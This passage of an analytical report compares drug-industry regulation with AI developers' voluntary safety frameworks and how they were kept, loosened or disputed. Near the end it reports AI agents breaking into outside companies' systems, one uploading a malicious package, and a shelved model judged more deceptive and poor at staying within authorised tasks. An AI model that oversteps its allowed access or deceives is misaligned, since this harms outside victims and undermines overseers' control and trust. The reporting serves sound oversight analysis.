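Insurance Journal (2016) reported that Merck later paid $4.85 billion to settle thousands of patients' lawsuits, $1.9 billion in legal costs and $950 million to the government. The government's case concerned marketing, and a Merck subsidiary pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Merck spokesman Heinley (2006) called any suggestion that the company had behaved improperly "simply false" and said that its marketing had been balanced and accurate.

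These payments were large, but the settlement with patients came in November 2007, more than seven years after VIGOR. If managers in 2000 had foreseen it exactly, the impatient company in the earlier example (β = 0.75) would have valued a payment of $4.85 billion seven years away at about $650 million, roughly a quarter of Vioxx's peak annual sales. The patient company (β = 0.95) would have valued it at $3.4 billion.

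Merck also paid for only part of the harm. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts the toll at about 100,000 unnecessary heart attacks in the United States and 10,000 deaths, while *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of 40,000 to 60,000 deaths. Even if only 10,000 people died, the settlement comes to $485,000 per death, with nothing left for people who survived their heart attacks. American agencies typically value preventing a death at several million dollars when they decide whether a regulation is worthwhile. Merck was solvent, and thousands of its victims were identifiable and had lawyers. Those conditions are less likely to hold for an AI developer whose model contributed to a cyberattack, so it would probably pay for an even smaller share of the harm.

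### How companies came to register their trials

*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes a Merck trial of Vioxx whose published report omitted the deaths of some participants. The report's lead author said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, and written the first draft. If a company has to register a trial publicly before it begins, outsiders at least know that the results exist and can ask for them.

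Individual companies did little to make it normal to register trials publicly. The British company Glaxo Wellcome promised in 1998 to register its own. But in June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued its successor, GlaxoSmithKline, for concealing unfavourable trials of the antidepressant Paxil in children. The company settled within three months, paying $2.5 million and agreeing to publish summaries of its trials online. The US government had opened a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many companies left trials out or entered them without naming the drug.

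In September 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a new trial only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule took effect in July 2005. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran a trial register, counted 13,153 trials on it in May 2005 and 22,714 in October. Drug companies need articles in respected journals to persuade doctors, so the rule gave them an immediate reason to register. It worked because the journals acted together. Otherwise, a company could have taken its trial to a journal that didn't require registration.

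In 2007, Congress required sponsors to register most drug trials beyond the earliest stage and to report many of the results. The FDA (2026) found no results on the register for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and its commissioner said that they should publish results regardless of the effect on a company's share price. Concern about share prices can't explain all of the missing results, because some of these trials had public funding. Academic researchers also have little to gain from writing up a disappointing result.

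### Studies promised after approval

Trials before approval usually involve too few people to reveal rare side effects, so the FDA often asks companies to keep studying a drug once it is on sale. The company pays for these studies after it has started earning revenue from the drug.

*FDA's Monitoring of Postmarketing Study Commitments* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2006) explains that companies were eager to agree to studies while they waited for approval, but the FDA in most cases had no power to punish them if they later failed to do them. Of the progress reports due in 2004, 35% were missing or gave no information on the unfinished studies. In September 2006, companies had not started 71% of the 1,259 studies still open for drugs, according to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drug and Biologics Firms* (2007). The agency classed only 3% as delayed, because a study did not count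 as delayed until its planned starting date had passed.

In 2007, three years after the Vioxx withdrawal, Congress let the FDA require safety studies after a drug's approval and fine companies that failed to do them. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, published in 2026, shows that 30% of the 1,636 required studies still open in September 2024 were behind schedule or had been stopped early.

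| Outcome by September 2024 | Required by law (316 studies) | Agreed but not required (100 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 35% | 69% |
| Behind schedule | 24% | 10% |
| Released by the FDA from the duty | 20% | 13% |
| Still open and on schedule | 21% | 8% |

Companies kept more of their voluntary commitments than of their legally required ones, but this doesn't show that voluntary commitments work better, because the voluntary studies are often easier. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that only 33 of the 331 voluntary commitments made when the FDA approved new drugs between 2009 and 2012 were for new clinical trials. The required studies include trials in children, which are slow and made up about half of the required studies that were off schedule.

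Researchers have found frequent delays in two kinds of required study. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious illness on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if it agrees to confirm later that patients do better. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) found that 54 of the 100 confirmatory trials completed or due by September 2021 were late. Companies had finished half of the late trials, typically a year after the deadline. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) found delays in 65 of 137 required studies in children. The FDA cannot fine companies for delaying these pediatric studies. It sent warning letters about nine studies, and seven were still unfinished, typically about four years later.

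Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*, reports a more favourable result from July 2026. Maximilian Siebert and colleagues found that companies had completed 76 of 88 safety and efficacy trials promised when the FDA approved their drugs between 2016 and 2023. The count included trials that finished late, and only 59 of the 370 drugs examined had a qualifying trial. Most companies seem to do the trials they promise eventually, but often years late, while patients keep taking the drug.

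Trials can be delayed without bad faith, because patients have less reason to join one when their doctor can prescribe the drug. But Mezher (2019), in *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication*, reported that companies rarely ran further trials of a drug for its first FDA-approved use without a requirement or a written commitment. Such a trial costs money, and bad results could reduce the drug's existing sales.

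In December 2022, Congress strengthened the FDA's power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. When the FDA uses this power, the company must start paying for the trial and recruiting patients while it still needs the FDA's approval.

### Asilomar

Biologists working with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, limited their own experiments before anyone had been hurt. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments because nobody knew whether altered bacteria might spread disease. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They decided that researchers should match their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and put off the most dangerous ones (Berg, Baltimore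 and colleagues, 1975, *Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*).

The pause was a smaller sacrifice for these scientists than a similar one would be for an AI developer. It lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, and nobody had a product on the market. Most of the American scientists depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from laboratories that broke them. Scientists still risked losing a discovery to a rival. Nobody can tell how much harm the pause prevented, because the feared accidents never happened and later experiments suggested that the risks had been overestimated.

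There was commercial interest from the start. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech, the first company built on it, opened in 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Bills to extend them to everyone failed in Congress, although some cities, beginning with Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them mandatory. From 1980, the NIH invited companies to submit their plans for voluntary review and offered to protect their trade secrets. Several did, but the NIH had no power to inspect the rest, so there is little systematic evidence on how well companies complied.

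Asilomar's rules also left out much of what companies wanted to do. As OODA Loop points out, the scientists had academic research in mind, while companies intended to make products, and the standards for those came later. In 1986 the federal government divided responsibility for these products among the FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers can agree to be careful before a disaster, but weak evidence that companies would keep such an agreement while selling competing products.

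### What approval before sale would change for AI

An American drug company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so skipping a required trial does not get the drug to market sooner. This removes much of the reward for cutting tests short. In the example of the six-week delay, the AI developer earns $300 million by launching at once. If a regulator had to approve the model first and would not do so without the tests, the developer would earn nothing by skipping them. Rivals would face the same wait, so the developer would also have less reason to fear losing customers by being careful.

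The regulator's independence matters as much as the timing. The FDA decides whether a company's evidence is good enough, whereas AI developers that sign the EU's code of practice set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

Approval does not remove every incentive to hide bad news. Companies still design and run most of their own trials, and a drug can pass those trials and later prove dangerous, as Vioxx did. Around 4% of new drugs are eventually withdrawn because of serious side effects that the earlier trials missed, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*. People can also be exposed to a drug before it is approved for sale, as thousands of Americans were to thalidomide. An AI developer can similarly use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a rule that applied only to sales would not cover an accident during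 that time.

Regulators would also find it harder to decide what tests an AI model must pass than what tests a drug must pass. A drug trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't, and the drug stays the same afterwards. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model would help cause a catastrophe, and developers update their models constantly. Patents give drug companies years of protected sales in which to recover the cost of long trials, while an AI model may be out of date within a year. An approval process as slow as the FDA's would keep most models off the market until they were obsolete, and a much faster one might miss the dangers that take longest to find.

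The drug industry's record suggests that if a regulator approved AI models quickly and let developers finish the slower tests afterwards, many of those tests would be late. It also suggests that the regulator could reduce these delays by requiring developers to start the tests before launch and barring them from selling the model if they did not finish.

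## What AI developers have adopted, kept and dropped

No American regulator has to approve an AI model before a developer sells it, so the public depends largely on developers' promises. The leading developers made most of their safety promises before AI had caused any disaster on the scale of the Tenerife air crash or the Bhopal gas leak. Since 2025, several of them have weakened their most expensive promise, to stop if they could not make a model safe enough.

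| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to human-level AI first |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make eight commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its own |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its own; companies at a summit in Seoul promise to write frameworks |
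| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a risky system |
| May 2025 | Anthropic first applies its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons |
| August and September 2025 | xAI and Google publish looser versions of their frameworks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause whatever its competitors do |
| July to September 2026 | Four developers disclose or confirm that their models broke into outside systems |
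| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |

### The first promises

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use the model for spam and fake news. It released the full version nine months later. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so the delay cost it almost no revenue.

In July 2023, seven companies with AI products, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models, protect the model weights, share information about risks and report publicly on what the models could do. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

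Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, was more specific. If a model passed a set threshold, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December.

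At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Twelve of them did. The six that Stelling and colleagues list as having published nothing, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, faced no penalty.

### Why companies promised before a disaster

When the companies made these promises, keeping them required little sacrifice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that until then its models had been too weak to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. For more than a year, the framework therefore required OpenAI to run tests and write reports but gave it no reason to give up a launch.

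Impatience can even make a company more willing to promise a pause. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the company will have to pause in three years, at a cost of $1 billion. The patient company in the earlier example (β = 0.95) would value that expected cost at $171 million today. The impatient one (β = 0.75) would value it at $84 million, or less if it expected to rewrite the promise before then. Early adoption is therefore poor evidence that developers were thinking long-term.

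Expected regulation also influenced adoption. The White House signatories said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. A company that writes the first version of a rule has some influence over the final one. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped its policy would become an industry standard or inform AI laws, as later happened with California's SB 53.

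No government had asked for anything as strict as Anthropic's promise to pause. Its founders had left OpenAI to start a company built around safety, and their beliefs explain the promise better than government pressure does. Those beliefs also seem the best explanation of why Anthropic went first. Reputation probably helped the idea spread, because customers, recruits and officials can easily see a framework. The best explanation of why so many companies joined seems to be that a framework demanded little of them. These judgements rest on timing and on what companies wrote about themselves, and no study has separated the motives.

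### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, for 480 scores each. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

| Company | Score | Ownership at the end of 2024 |
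|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Private |
| Anthropic | 80% | Private |
| Google | 77% | Listed |
| Microsoft | 73% | Listed |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each | Listed |
| IBM | 53% | Listed |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | Listed |
| Cohere | 43% | Private |
| Adobe, Palantir | 37% each | Listed |
| Inflection, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | Private |
| Apple | 13% | Listed |

The 16 companies averaged 53%. All of them had reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. There was much less evidence that companies had kept promises that take more effort or give outsiders more power. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments, and only those two had agreements that let the government's AI safety institute examine their models directly. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their safety teams enough authority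 or resources.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made images and sound, with an average of 92%. Many received the points automatically because they make neither, but even the eight that do averaged 84%. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

Protection of model weights scored lowest, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, so the most likely explanation for the low scores is secrecy. A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves. Some of the eleven also train few models of their own. The score is a good measure of what the public can verify about security, but it doesn't reliably show how secure the weights are.

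The method can also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. And a high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, since companies may have committed to things they were already doing. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

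### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' written safety frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for every criterion would score 54%, so most could promise far more by copying what others have already written.

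The companies scored highest on describing how they decide whether to launch, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. The median score for measures to keep a model from escaping human control was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

These scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational standard, drawn from industries with decades of practice. They could judge whether a framework contains a threshold, for example, but not whether the threshold is sensible or whether anyone follows it. They work for SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

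The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assesses companies' conduct more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used mostly public material and a survey that five of the companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+. The reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds.

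| Developer | White House commitments (to end of 2024) | Framework (December 2025) | Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Fourth place |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | Fail |

Several of the reviewers had publicly expressed serious concern about AI risk before taking part, so they may have graded more harshly than others would have. Mistral, which also failed, objected that the index penalises developers who publish their weights and leave safety controls to the customer. Neither Mistral nor xAI answered the survey, which probably lowered their scores whatever they do in private.

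Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest in all three exercises. The agreement among the exercises is less reassuring than it looks, because companies score higher in all three if they publish a lot.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework, adding that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, refusing to give the same help prevents less harm, so the rival's release lowers *p* in the adoption condition.

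The argument is reasonable up to a point, and OpenAI attached conditions. It must confirm that the rival's release has happened, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. But OpenAI judges the risk itself, while a competitor is taking its customers. The last condition also sets a low standard, because a company can meet it by doing slightly more than a rival that does almost nothing.

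OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also moved persuasion out of the framework. The company said it would address persuasion by limiting political campaigning and investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both changes. According to The Decoder, the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

OpenAI kept one strict commitment in the 2025 version. If a model reached the highest danger level, for instance by helping an expert create a new threat comparable to the worst known pathogens, OpenAI would halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

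### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic went further in February 2026. The third major version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did, but it moved that promise to the list of what the whole industry should do.

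Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was that if a careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The second was that the test results were ambiguous. Anthropic's models could pass most quick tests of biology knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it had no strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. The third was that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND has described security that could stop the most capable governments' hackers as "currently not possible".

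The argument about competition depends on Anthropic being more careful than the developers that would overtake it. In Gan's model, where all developers are alike, one company's restraint still makes a catastrophe less likely. Restraint could instead make a catastrophe more likely if Anthropic's safety research helps everyone, or if rivals would speed up to exploit the company's absence, but nobody has measured either effect.

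Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, it will wait until it can too. The promise doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, when commercial pressure would be strongest.

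In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports a more revealing reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite conclusion would have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Boeing's promised discount to Southwest had created similar pressure.

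A company can relieve this pressure by removing the consequence or by letting someone else judge the result. Anthropic has mostly removed the consequence, but it has also moved towards letting others judge the result. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In certain circumstances, outside reviewers without major conflicts of interest must examine the report and publish their comments. Anthropic also sets public safety goals for itself, which it can change.

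The 2026 revision was the largest of several. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the old schedule made teams test often instead of well. In May 2025, the month its stricter security standard first applied to a model, it narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It said weapon-makers were more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal it. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but both changes made the policy easier to meet.

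To meet the standard in its old policy, Anthropic built expensive filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It has kept them running since May 2025 and described the cost as reasonable. This is the best example so far of a voluntary promise leading a developer to build a safeguard mainly for the benefit of outsiders, though the evidence comes from the company itself.

### Google and xAI

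Google DeepMind's 2025 revision formally allowed it to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Stelling and colleagues also found that several thresholds had become vaguer. One had been AI that doubles the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, but the new version refers only to "historical rates". Google described its approach as balancing safety with innovation, but gave no clear justification for the individual changes. Google did cover more types of risk than any other company, including manipulation.

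xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version in August promised only that xAI "may" give qualified outsiders fuller versions of what it publishes. The draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed a month after releasing Grok 4, a model that exceeded the ones for hacking. Stelling and colleagues found no stated reason for these changes. They caution that a company can simplify its public text and keep or even strengthen its internal practice.

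### Disputes about whether companies followed their rules

In its final framework, xAI did set one clear limit. It said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors developers' promises, xAI released a coding model a week later that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

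In one of two other cases Gallagher describes from February 2026, Google released an upgraded reasoning mode for Gemini and relied on safety tests of an earlier model, although the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, up from the earlier model's 31.1%. Google said it had done additional tests, and a week later it published a report on what seems to have been the underlying model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable at hacking, without clearly meeting the requirement in its own safety framework for safeguards against a model that acts against its instructions. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework gives this reading some support because it mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the danger. But its list of safeguards required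 for large-scale use inside the company makes no exception for models without that ability. OpenAI interpreted the requirement itself, as there was no independent body to settle the question.

Gallagher belongs to a group that looks for violations, so these cases do not show how often companies keep their commitments. But in each case, the stricter reading of the company's commitment would have delayed a product, and the company adopted the looser one.

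New laws have given developers another reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, which Gallagher calls much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. OpenAI likewise keeps its more ambitious practices in its voluntary document, outside the governance framework it wrote for the new laws. Having two documents may help developers retain ambitious promises, since they can publish them in the voluntary one without risking a fine.

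### After the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked outside companies. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. Its post *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to hide what they had done.

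CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed the reports.

The developers may have had less choice about disclosure than it seems, because their victims could have revealed the incidents themselves and California already required developers to report certain incidents. Still, Anthropic published an unflattering judgement of its own models while preparing to sell shares to the public, when it had strong reasons to play down the news.

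OpenAI's next decision, to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, was probably more expensive. It had planned to release the model in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

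This is the clearest known case of a leading developer giving up a launch because of its own safety tests. But the sacrifice was limited, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The fault would also have hurt the company quickly, because businesses want an AI agent with access to their accounts to follow instructions, and another break-in so soon after July would have badly damaged OpenAI's reputation. The decision shows that OpenAI will delay a model over a fault that customers would notice, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do about a danger that fell mainly on outsiders and might not appear for years.

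| Practice | Main cost to the developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting what models can do | Very low | All 16 White House signatories did it |
| Publishing a framework | Low | Twelve companies did, six signatories did not |
| Filters against weapons misuse | Engineering work and some blocked customers | Anthropic has kept them since 2025 |
| Disclosing break-ins | Reputation | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, Meta and Google confirmed |
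| Shelving a finished model | Weeks of lost sales | OpenAI did it once, after its own break-in |
| Pausing alone for as long as necessary | Possibly the company's place in the market | Four leading developers weakened or dropped the promise |

The table roughly fits the adoption condition. Developers widely adopted practices that required little of them, kept moderately demanding ones in some cases, and dropped the most demanding promise before they had to carry it out. They began with fairly specific rules and made many of them vaguer, although they have also begun to accept more outside evaluation. By contrast, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program added detailed codes after Bhopal, and later outside checks.

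### Do listed and private developers behave differently?

The scores give little support to the view that quarterly results and a daily share price are the main obstacle to safety. If they were, private developers should have adopted and kept more than listed ones. In the White House study, the ten listed companies average 52% and the six private ones 53%. For the frameworks, the six companies that were listed in December 2025 average 17% and the six private ones 21%. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the private average falls to 15%.

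OpenAI and Anthropic stand out, but their founders started both with an explicit safety mission, so nobody can tell from these figures whether private ownership or the mission explains why. Size matters too, because small private companies such as Cohere have fewer people to write policies, and their models are less dangerous.

Both listed and private developers have weakened their safety promises. Google was listed when it loosened its framework, while OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were private when they loosened theirs. The written reasons from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google point to competition, since each refers to what other developers do and none mentions earnings or investors. That is weak evidence against short-termism, however, because a company is unlikely to say publicly that it relaxed a safety rule to please its shareholders. Private developers also have investors to satisfy, and Anthropic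 changed its policy only months before filing to list its shares.

Two of the leading developers have recently gone public, which should in principle allow a comparison of each company before and after listing. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's index a month after its parent, SpaceX, went public, which is too soon for the listing to have changed much. xAI had also already weakened its framework the year before, while it was still private. Meta, which has been public since 2012, rose from sixth to fourth in the same index.

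Anthropic went public little more than two weeks ago and has not yet had to report quarterly results as a listed company. It rewrote its policy in February and issued four more versions by 8 July, all before the listing. If being listed does make Anthropic less careful, the effect would more likely appear in 2027, when staff can sell more of their shares and the company reports its first disappointing quarter.

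Even a perfect pattern among so few companies would prove little. Of the six large developers in the White House study that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, the two private ones ranked first and second. If ownership had no effect, that would still happen by chance one time in fifteen. In 2026, new state laws, the break-ins and the White House accord affected listed and private developers at the same time, which makes the comparison harder. Companies also begin to change before they list. Anthropic filed confidentially in June and probably had future shareholders in mind well before November.

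Researchers could learn more by following Anthropic and OpenAI over several years. The two companies sell similar products and face similar laws, but so far only Anthropic has listed on the stock market. For each new model, both could publish how many days they spent on safety tests, how long outside evaluators had access, and whether any result changed the launch date. If testing became shorter at Anthropic after the listing and stayed the same at OpenAI, that would be evidence that the stock market affects safety testing. Neither company has to publish these figures, and a change in them would be easier to hide than a change in a safety framework.
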